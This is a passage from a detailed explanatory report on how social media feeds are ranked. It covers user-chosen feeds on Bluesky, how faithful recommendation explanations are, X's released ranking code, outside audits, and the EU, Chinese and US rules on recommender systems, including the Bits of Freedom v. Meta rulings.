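The combined effect is very small, equivalent to a 1.5-point reduction, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warm towards their own side. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three, so a result that only just passes the usual threshold deserves some caution. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

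Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X, so a platform that changed its ranking would not always lose viewing time. Participants, mainly those given Add News or Challenging Stereotypes, also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued.

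In both experiments, the researchers chose the rankings. Participants agreed to let someone alter their feeds, but they did not decide they wanted less hostility. In the *Science* study, 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. Someone who could choose might switch off Add News because it made the feed less pleasant, even though it reduced hostility. People who choose a constructive feed may also be less hostile to begin with. A better test of middleware would offer the choice to a random half of the participants, then compare the two halves, including people who were offered the choice but never used it.

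MySky's makers cite the Prosocial Ranking Challenge as evidence that "bridging" feeds reduce polarisation. In that challenge, the ranking that only promoted bridging posts had no significant effect, but the one that also demoted toxic posts did. MySky's constructiveness score accounts for both bridging and toxicity, so it resembles the more successful ranking, but MySky's users were not randomly assigned to it.

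### Few people build feeds, and defaults remain powerful

Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 Bluesky feeds made by 41,955 people, about one in 800 of the accounts they found. About 44 per cent of the feeds had no likes, which the researchers used as a stand-in for subscribers. The rest had a median of three likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Most feeds match keywords or hashtags. Some makers who used text-matching rules said they did not fully understand the rules, so they changed them as little as possible.

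Users don't all have to build their own feeds, because one maker can serve many people. The custom feed with the most likes on Bluesky is For You. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else those people have liked recently, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. This is collaborative filtering, as in GroupLens. Zhou and colleagues see the feed's success as a sign that even an open system reproduces the personalised algorithms of the large platforms. But its users chose it over Bluesky's own Discover feed, which suggests they wanted personalisation from someone else, or just a version that worked better.

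People can choose a feed only if they know it exists. One feed maker complained that Bluesky's list of feeds still showed new users the same ones as two years earlier, mostly in English. Another had sent thousands of messages to tell people about feeds. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bluesky could recommend feeds that match people's interests, but whoever designed those recommendations would gain power over which feeds succeed. Changing the default or asking people to choose when they sign up would reach those who never look at the list.

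### Friends' posts and private data

If Ruth lets another company rank her Facebook feed, that company needs access to her friends' posts, which her friends have not agreed to. Fukuyama argues that such services, known as middleware, should not have access to privately shared posts. Keller considers this good for privacy but very damaging to middleware. In the data she cites, an average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 had public statuses. A service limited to those 54 friends' posts could hardly compete with Facebook's own ranking. But sharing private posts would risk another Cambridge Analytica, the scandal in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data through their friends.

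An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a compromise in which a few accredited, tightly secured intermediaries would hold the data and deal with a larger number of ranking services. This would limit how many companies see private posts, but would also give those intermediaries a lot of power. The section "What the law requires" covers platforms' legal duties to open up to other services.

Browser extensions can read whatever the user can see, so they don't need the platform's permission, but they don't solve the privacy problem. Alexandria, for example, sends posts to an outside server for rating. Platforms may also object. Facebook threatened to block New York University researchers whose extension recorded political advertisements, saying the extension could also see posts by users' friends.

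Posts on Bluesky are public, so feed makers mainly lack data on users' behaviour. One maker told Zhou and colleagues in an interview that the company has begun to give feed makers the same detailed interaction records it uses for Discover. These records should improve recommendations, but they also let more people collect data on what each user does.

### Who pays for the ranking

Keller recalls an earlier project, the Internet Content Rating Association, which aimed to have outside organisations rate websites so users could choose filters they trusted. The work was hard and unpaid, and the organisations never came forward.

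People did build feeds for Bluesky, but mostly as hobbyists. Costs depend heavily on the method. For You runs on a gaming computer in its maker's living room for $30 a month, and Willison reports that the maker thinks it could serve all of Bluesky's daily users with a cheaper algorithm. MySky's full software costs thousands of dollars a month to run because it has to analyse every post. Its makers therefore offer other developers access to their system, much as Keller hoped middleware providers would share basic information about posts. She also warned that shared assessments could make different services too alike. If many feeds used MySky's constructiveness score, for example, they would all repeat its mistakes.

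Donations no longer cover the server costs of one popular tool for building feeds. Feeds can also carry advertising, which Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* promotes to makers as a way to earn income. One of the largest news feeds earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year through Graze, with advertisements making up about 2 per cent of its posts. Its maker donated about half of this to projects on the AT Protocol and lets users hide the advertisements. But a maker who depended on advertising would have some of the same reasons as a platform to keep people scrolling.

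### Whether chosen feeds are narrower

Several critics of Fukuyama's proposal, listed in *The Future of Platform Power*, argued that middleware would not stop toxic content and might even intensify it. Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies have a legitimate right to use their power to suppress this danger. In that reply, he defends people's freedom to choose a hostile or one-sided feed but doesn't show that few people would choose one.

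The evidence is mixed on whether ranking feeds by stated preferences narrows what people see. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which could reinforce echo chambers. Some of Bonsai's users discovered sources they would not otherwise have seen, and one said the feed was much more diverse. Another felt uncomfortable writing rules about which news to see, but recognised that ordinary feeds create echo chambers too. Barua and colleagues tested Compass, the YouTube extension, and found that feeds steered more closely towards people's stated preferences were about as diverse as the others. The Bonsai and Compass tests had only 15 participants each, and a feed with varied topics may not have varied political views.

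A narrow feed is also less of a problem if it is only one of several. On Bluesky, Ruth could keep a feed devoted to medieval history and open a general news feed the same evening.

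## Explaining recommendations and exposing the ranking rules

MySky shows its users how each part of the ranking affected a post's position. Large platforms disclose less about individual posts, but they publish other information that they also call transparency. The term has at least four meanings.

| | What people learn | How well it matches the ranking | What it helps a user decide |
|---|---|---|---|
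| Explanation of one recommendation | A reason why this post appeared | Well, if the reason really affected the post's position | Whether to correct the system |
| Description of the system | The main predictions and the data behind them | In outline, usually without the weights | Which controls to use |
| Published code | The rules, and sometimes the weights | Closely for the released parts, if the company runs the same code | Whether to trust the platform, once experts have read the code |
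| Outside tests | How the feed responds to different behaviour | They measure the running system but not its reasons | Whether a control works, or which feed to choose |

### Meta's system cards and explanations

Meta's system cards are web pages that describe in fairly plain language how each feed works. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, introduced 22 of them in 2023 in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*. The card for Instagram's suggested posts lists some of the data behind each prediction, such as how often the viewer opened the app in the past week. It gives no weights, and it doesn't explain what counts as informative when a language model rates posts.

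In the first section's example, lowering the weight on shares from 10 to 5 moved the documentary above the clip. A card without weights would be the same before and after that change, so Ruth could not learn from it why the clip came first. The card can still help her use the controls. According to Meta, pressing "Not interested" on a suggested Instagram post stops all suggestions from that author and may demote similar posts. If a documentary maker also posts short trailers, Ruth might prefer to scroll past a trailer she dislikes instead of pressing the button.

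Clegg accepted that many people will not find information that Meta puts on a website. The apps therefore have a "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature, which shows how a person's earlier activity "may have informed" the models that chose a video. The words "may have" are appropriate because a list of possible influences does not show how much each one mattered.

### Why a plausible reason can be wrong

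Some models allow exact explanations. Hu and colleagues could divide their *Spider-Man* recommendation into contributions from past viewing because the prediction was a sum with one term for each programme. In a neural network, the effect of one input usually depends on many others. Brown says engineers can explain such systems either by building a model that people can interpret from the start or by adding a "post hoc" explanation of an existing model's results. A post hoc explanation is faithful if the reason it gives really affected the result.

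Suppose that at midnight Ruth's app recommends a clip about a siege, with the explanation "Because you watch history videos". Engineers could test this explanation by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model.

| Change to the input | Predicted chance that Ruth finishes the clip |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Remove her history viewing | 57% |
| Change the time to 7 p.m. | 20% |

The time of day mattered far more than the reason the app gave, though that reason is plausible because Ruth does watch history videos and the clip is about history. If she believed the explanation and deleted "history" from her interests, she might lose her documentaries and keep getting midnight clips. The explanation also covers only one prediction, leaving out why the clip was among the candidates and how much weight the company gives to finishing a video.

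### Farah's mistaken guess

When platforms do not explain their recommendations, people make up their own theories, which researchers call folk theories. Brown cites several studies that found these theories are often inaccurate. He worries most about those that give people false beliefs about themselves.

In one example, Farah is a Muslim woman from a conservative family who has always been somewhat uncomfortable with her relatives' beliefs. While living abroad, she makes progressive Muslim friends and comes to see herself as progressive too. Then she notices that much of her feed is aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she behaves like one, so she spends more time with her progressive friends and less with her family. But the feed may show her these posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she is trying to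 overcome a conservative side she does not have.

Brown accepts that Farah might be happier with her new life. But he argues that she chose it for a bad reason, and that an explanation identifying her location as the reason for the posts could have prevented this. An unfaithful explanation could do more harm than none. If the app had told her that the posts were "based on your activity", she would have had more reason to believe her mistaken theory.

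Farah's case also shows a limit of testing one input at a time. Suppose her location and viewing history were each enough to bring up the posts. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so engineers would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They would have to remove both together to find the cause, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Farah is an invented character, and Brown gives no figures on how often people change their lives because of such guesses.

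### X's published code

When Twitter first released its ranking code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that outsiders could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". This would require the rules, the weights in the ranking score and the trained models that make the predictions. (The numbers inside a trained model are also called weights, but they are different from the weights in the ranking score.)

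| Release | Weights in the ranking score | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | In a separate file | Missing |
| September 2025 | All set to a default of zero | Missing |
| May 2026 | Formula without values in X's notes | A small version |
| August 2026 | Working values | "Phoenix" model, possibly not in full |

In January 2026 X published the source code for a rewritten system, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. X's notes on the 15 May update (X, 2026) mention no other update since January. The May update included a "mini" version of Phoenix, the model that predicts how people will respond to posts. Outsiders can run it to see how the stages fit together, but its predictions may differ from those of the full model.

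Antipov reports that the August release contains the ranking weights, the code that limits posts' visibility and Phoenix itself. It is unclear whether the release includes all the trained parameters of the Phoenix version that X uses. The May notes list no training data. Publishing the real training data could expose what individual people had read and liked.

Even with the ranking weights, Ruth could not work out how her feed was ranked. The weights show how much a reply counts, but not why the model predicts a 3 per cent chance that she will reply. According to X's notes, the company has removed most of its hand-written rules, and a neural network now estimates relevance from each user's history. More of the ranking therefore depends on the network's predictions, which are the hardest part to explain.

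Bekavac and Mayer examined how much outsiders could learn from X's 2025 code release, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until they found its cause or reached something X had not released. They found 13 such gaps, including the main ranking model and the definitions of Grok's labels.

The code still revealed things that an explanation of a single post probably would not. By 2025 the old multipliers for authors with a paid checkmark no longer had an effect, but the checkmark was still an input to the ranking model, which could use it to raise or lower a score. The code also included a Grok label for whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and the released code is consistent with that. But if X turns on a certain setting, the system records how many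 left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts it shows each viewer.

Reading the code carelessly can also lead to false accusations, because the release contained files that the current system no longer used, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to release all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check it against the running system.

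Along with the August code, X began testing a page called "Under the Hood". *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that the page shows people any labels that might limit the reach of their account or posts. People need at least ten posts from the past month to use it, according to *Auf GitHub* (Pensler). Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticises the tool for providing mostly aggregate statistics, in a raw data file that few people would want to open. In September X added notices about posts whose visibility it had reduced because of local laws, according to *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026). "Under the Hood" is for people who post, so it would not tell someone like Ruth, who only watches, why a clip appeared in her feed.

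### Tests from outside

Researchers can test a running feed without seeing its code or trusting the company's account of how it works. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study that used automated accounts during the 2024 US presidential election and found a right-leaning bias in the feeds X showed new accounts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's algorithm wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest.

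Such tests can also answer practical questions. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on TikTok suggest that Ruth should press "Not interested" instead of just skipping clips, which she could not learn from a list of predictions. But outside tests rarely identify the cause of what they find. A political bias could come from the choice of candidates, the ranking weights or the paid checkmark. To find out which, researchers would need both the code and its settings, which they seldom have. A 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly.

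### Previewing the effect of a like

An app can also show people what an action will do before they take it. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation*, tested this with a news site that had a panel of four recommended articles. Participants imagined that they were at an airport and had five minutes to choose articles to read on a flight. The site had several versions:

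- **Preview:** the panel showed how the recommendations would change while the mouse pointer was over the "like" button.
- **Instant:** the panel changed as soon as the person pressed "like".
- **Delayed:** the panel changed after every three likes.
- **Never:** the panel stayed the same.

Each version except the last came in two forms, one of which highlighted the changes. Eleven employees of a technology company each tried four versions in a laboratory, and 567 people recruited online each used one.

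In the laboratory, eight of the 11 participants liked the preview best, and nine liked the delayed version least. Several felt more in control because they could look before committing. One said they avoid "like" buttons on other services because liking a single hip-hop song might mark them as a hip-hop fan. Others found the constant changes distracting. Nine preferred to have the changes highlighted, although several disliked seeing which articles were about to disappear.

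Online participants with a preview were more selective. They were less likely to press "like" after holding the pointer over it for at least a second, and more likely to open or save a recommendation after they did press it. People with the two delayed versions pressed "like" most often, 7.5 and 8.5 times on average, compared with about 4.8 times in the instant and unchanging versions. Comments from the laboratory suggest this was because some frustrated people kept pressing the button just to make the panel change, which a company counting likes would have mistaken for enthusiasm.

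A preview runs the recommender and shows the result, so it avoids the problem of unfaithful reasons, although it doesn't give a reason itself. Ruth could see that liking one siege clip would fill her feed with clips, even if nobody could explain why. However, the recommender in the experiment was simple enough to run in a web browser. A large platform would have to run its ranking again for each preview, and phones have no mouse pointer. The sessions were also too short to show how a like affects recommendations weeks later.

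Schnabel and colleagues suggest that the system could treat an article as unwanted if someone previews its effect but does not press "like". This would give the platform more data, but participants had valued being able to look without consequences, and they would lose that. The paper also cites research in which having controls made people more satisfied, whether or not the controls did anything. A feeling of control is therefore weak evidence that a preview or an explanation helps people get what they want. The greater control reported by users of the YouTube extension Compass is weak evidence for the same reason.

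### Objections to disclosure

One objection to disclosure is that it helps manipulators. Clegg gives this reason for withholding some of the signals Meta uses to detect harmful posts. It is a strong reason to keep a spam filter's threshold secret, since spammers could otherwise stay just below it, but a much weaker reason not to tell Ruth that the time of day affected a recommendation. The case for keeping ranking weights secret falls in between. People already use X's code to write guides to gaining reach there, and a high weight on replies may encourage them to start arguments. But outsiders cannot judge whether a company keeps a particular detail secret for security or for its own convenience.

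Another objection is that hardly anyone reads this material. Code can still be useful if a few experts read it for everyone else, although experts make mistakes too. In 2023, *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, published by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, valued a reply at 27 retweets. The published weights made it worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. People can understand an explanation inside the app without an expert, but few will open it if they cannot act on what they learn.

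Disclosure can also move responsibility to users without giving them any power. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge this criticism of audits like theirs, because outsiders do the work of finding problems while the company decides whether to fix them. Explanations of single posts can have a similar effect. Telling Ruth that she sees clips because she watches clips may be accurate, but it presents the feed as her own doing. In the first section's example, the clip also came first because the company gave shares a weight of 10. A complete explanation would include both reasons. Ruth could try to watch fewer clips, but on most platforms only the company could change the weight.

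## What the law requires

No European law lets Ruth change the weight on shares either. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms to explain their ranking and the largest ones to offer a feed without profiling. Users who object to what a ranking is designed to achieve can therefore avoid it. Lawmakers in the EU, China and the United States have done much less to give users a say in what the ranking is designed to achieve.

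### What Articles 27 and 38 leave out

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires nearly all platforms with recommender systems, except those run by small companies, to describe the "main parameters" of their ranking in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. The description must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Freshfields' *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* points out that companies need not list every parameter. They also need not publish weights, which Meta's system cards leave out.

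If a platform already has several ways of ordering its content, the article also requires it to let users choose one and switch at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the app it affects. This rule does not require a platform with a single ranking to add another.

Article 38 fills this gap for very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Prighter's copy of the text, these platforms must provide, for each recommender system, at least one option "which is not based on profiling". EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

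Article 38 doesn't specify what should replace the profiled feed. A platform can show the newest posts from followed accounts, or whatever is popular. TikTok's version, introduced in 2023, showed videos that were popular locally and around the world. Ruth might see more prank clips on a feed like that than on the profiled one.

Neither article obliges a platform to follow a user's stated preferences. An app could ask Ruth what she wants, ignore her answer and still comply with both. A feed that followed her written request might even count as profiling, because it would process data about her interests. If so, the platform could not use it as the Article 38 option. Yet *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes a broader aim from the DSA's introductory text, that users should be able to "influence how information is presented to them".

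Amazon has resisted even the limited duty in Article 38 to offer recommendations without profiling. It asked the EU's General Court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, to lift the duty. The court dismissed the case in November 2025 (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*, 2025).

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

The most detailed ruling on these articles so far came from a Dutch court. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025, ahead of a national election.

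On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. Fabbri quotes its reasoning that moving between sections of an app is not a deliberate decision to go back to profiling. Having to repeat the choice also causes "choice fatigue", which the court considered contrary to the DSA's ban on manipulative design. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choice until they change it, and to make the option easy to reach where it was hard to find. The order mainly concerned how long the choice lasts and how easily people can find it, although Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) describes the result as a right to view posts chronologically.

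Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. It made them in about three, on 6 January 2026, although around 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta also appealed, but shortly before the hearing it withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) therefore deals mostly with urgency and penalties. On 10 March the judges upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the maximum after 100 days of non-compliance. The judges also rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that the small arrow beside "For You" on Instagram was too obscure, because they thought people would recognise it as a menu.

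The orders came from urgent proceedings, so they are provisional, and they apply only in the Netherlands. Meta plans to contest the breach itself in a full trial. In May 2026 it also took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, has made a complaint against Meta under the same articles, and the European digital rights network EDRi (2026) has made one against YouTube.

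Meta argues that the matter belongs to the European Commission and other regulators, not to national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound but asks why the Commission had issued no guidance on Article 27(3) by July 2026. In August 2025, the Commission did invite bids for research into how often people use such controls.

Trattner wants every explicit request to persist, and the ruling requires this for one setting. It does not apply to "Not interested" or to a list of topics. Bits of Freedom also complained that the apps removed important functions for people who chose the unprofiled feed, but it made no legal claim about this, so the judges did not rule on it. The ruling therefore requires Meta to preserve the choice of feed but does not stop it from making the unprofiled feed less attractive.

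### Commission cases about engagement

The Commission, which supervises very large platforms, has focused on harm. Under Articles 34 and 35, these platforms must assess the risks their design poses to society and users' well-being, then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

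In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised" recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It announced a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July, objecting that users can easily dismiss Meta's time limits and calling for a recommender that is "less engagement-oriented" (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). That phrase concerns the aim of the ranking but does not specify what should replace engagement.

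The Commission went further on 6 November, in a case about "rabbit holes" on TikTok, which are long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials want TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want rather than on signals such as viewing time. The officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. If the demand is upheld, it would come closer than anything in Articles 27 and 38 to giving users a say in what they are shown.

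Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules because they were concerned about repetition. According to the Commission, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and "Not interested" stops working after a while. Tests by Kaplan and colleagues found a more lasting effect. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the Commission keeps its exact methods secret so that platforms cannot adapt to them.

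These cases may change how feeds work, but a preliminary finding is an accusation, which the company can contest before the Commission decides. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the July finding against Meta "contestable" and argues that the decision is better understood as strategic and symbolic. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sees implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds, and officials told reporters they were looking beyond TikTok.

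Even a final decision would help Ruth only indirectly. Articles 34 and 35 address risks to society, and an evening spent on prank clips when she would rather have watched videos about medieval trade hardly counts as one, unless it is part of compulsive use. A platform could also break up harmful runs of videos and still choose everything else by watch time. The phrase "what users explicitly say" also needs a definition. TikTok already uses explicit signals if likes count, but it has far less data to work with if only requests and survey answers do.

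### What auditors check

Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors assess whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, including those on recommender systems, and give an opinion on each. For Article 27, they can compare the published parameters with the system's actual inputs. For Article 38, they can check that every recommender has an option labeled as free of profiling and that this option does not profile users.

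The law imposes no general duty to follow stated preferences, so a platform can comply with both articles even if its topic controls do very little. Auditors may examine those controls if the company relies on them to reduce a risk, because Article 35 requires its measures to be effective. They would then test whether the controls reduce harm, which may be irrelevant to a wish like Ruth's.

### Stronger rules for minors

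The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors address more directly what a ranking should follow. They recommend that platforms prioritise what young users explicitly tell them over signals from their behaviour. Feedback such as "show me less" should have a lasting effect, and minors should be able to reset their recommendations completely and permanently.

The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the European Commission interprets Article 28 of the DSA, which requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission has used them as a standard in enforcement, citing them in a preliminary finding of July 2026 to argue that TikTok should show minors' posts only to people the minors have accepted. That finding concerned who can see the posts, so it does not show how strictly the Commission will apply the advice on feedback and resets.

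In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which Martin says would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Meta's Reels ranking already includes predicted survey answers, so a company might satisfy the word "solely" by adding one such term with a small weight. A duty to include users' answers would therefore have little effect without a rule on how much they count.

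The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would deal with manipulative and addictive design under consumer law. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to both measures, so neither binds any platform yet.

### Why the AI Act hardly reaches feeds

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Outside those places, a company that uses an emotion recognition system must generally tell the people exposed to it.

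The Act defines such systems by their use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A music app that estimated a listener's mood from their tone of voice would meet the definition. A feed that infers from someone's viewing that they recently had a breakup probably would not, even if its inference were more accurate. The rule therefore does not cover the kind of inference that feeds make most often.

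Another ban covers manipulative or deceptive techniques, and a separate one covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Losing an hour's sleep to video clips would be unlikely to meet that test. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to class the recommenders of very large social media platforms as high-risk, which would have brought stricter duties, but the final Act left them out. Fabbri has asked whether this was a missed opportunity.

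### China's switch and its user tags

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to platforms of any size and cover adults as well as children. Under Article 17, companies must let users choose recommendations that do not target their personal characteristics, or give them a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Companies must also let users select or delete the tags the system uses to describe them.

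The DSA has no equivalent of the rule on tags. Under that rule, Ruth could delete "pranks" and keep her recommendations for history videos, which an off switch doesn't allow. But a tag only describes a user's interests, so deleting it doesn't change the purpose of the ranking. The app could still look for whatever history videos kept her watching longest. Deleting a label may also leave the underlying pattern in the model, as with Instagram's list of interests.

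The rules forbid companies from designing algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and require them to promote "mainstream values". The government thus directly helps decide what a feed should favour, while individuals can adjust only how the system describes them.

### American laws and the Meta settlement

US states have mostly tried to keep personalised feeds away from minors. In 2024, California and New York passed laws that forbid platforms from showing a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the detailed rules. California's law covers users the company knows are minors, and from January 2027 it also covers anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult.

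California's broad definition of an addictive feed covers ranking by information that users have provided, as well as by their behaviour, with exceptions for such things as searches and requests for a particular author. A 15-year-old's standing request for history documentaries might therefore make a feed legally "addictive", even if the feed used that request instead of her watch time. The law can thus discourage personalisation that users control, although it was written to stop a different kind.

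Companies argue that selecting and ordering posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block California's feed rules in a case brought by the trade group NetChoice. The court did block a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits against the law that November.

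A settlement can include terms that courts might strike down in a statute. Meta reached a settlement on 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began over claims that Instagram and Facebook drove compulsive use by young people. According to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, the agreement covers 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and will pay up to about $17 billion. Jackson reports that some critics doubt the terms would have survived constitutional scrutiny if a law or court had imposed them. One term supports their doubt, since Meta agreed to hide like counts from teenagers by default, much as the blocked Californian rule would have required.

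The terms set a two-hour daily limit across both apps for teenagers and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. Teenagers must also have the option of a non-personalised feed. Meta says that teenagers can make this feed their default, that parents can require it, and that the company will remind teenagers of the option from time to time. An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), and most duties last ten years. Only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the terms, so a teenager whose setting did not persist could not sue under the agreement.

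The settlement still needed court approval when it was announced. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that the judgment was entered on 26 August. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) gives the deadline for the non-personalised feed as four months after the settlement takes effect, which would be late December if it took effect on 26 August. About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar measures, so the agreement could lead other apps to add the same kind of switch.

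### What an off switch can and cannot do

The table compares the measures by whether they let users influence the aim of the ranking or only leave it.

| Measure | Who can use it | Way out | Say in the ranking's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | All users of very large platforms in the EU | Yes | No |
| EU guidelines on minors | Minors in the EU, if platforms follow them | Yes | Some, through lasting feedback |
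| China's 2022 rules | Users in China | Yes | Little; users can edit tags |
| California and New York | Minors | Yes, by default | No; parents can only allow the feed |
| Meta settlement | US teenagers | Yes | No |

A switch has several advantages. Lawmakers can require one without a theory of what people want, and a court can check whether it works, as the judges in Amsterdam did. It also keeps the state from deciding what anyone should watch. People who distrust a platform's inferences can refuse them all, and if enough people do, the company has a reason to improve its ranking. Australia's proposed off switch would have the same advantages.

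But Ruth can't get rid of her midnight clips without also giving up the documentaries that the app found through people with similar tastes. Even a working switch can replace one problem with another, as Meta's experiment with chronological feeds showed. Companies may also mistake low use of the switch for approval of ranking by engagement.

The platform also designs the feed that doesn't use profiling, and it earns more if people find that feed dull. A law could counter this by setting duties for the profiled feed itself. For example, it could make Trattner's persistence requirement a legal duty and have auditors test whether platforms comply. The guidelines on minors already recommend that feedback have a lasting effect. Such a law would only have to make platforms act on instructions they have chosen to accept, without defining a good feed.

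Lawmakers could also require platforms to let competitors rank their posts, so that users who want a different aim could choose a company that shares it. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, requires dominant messaging services to work with rivals, but not social media feeds. It also gives users a right to move their data, which helps them leave a platform more than it helps them change its ranking. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, goes further by requiring social media companies to let users share their data and connections with other services. Neither law plainly requires Facebook to let MySky or anyone else order the posts inside its own app.
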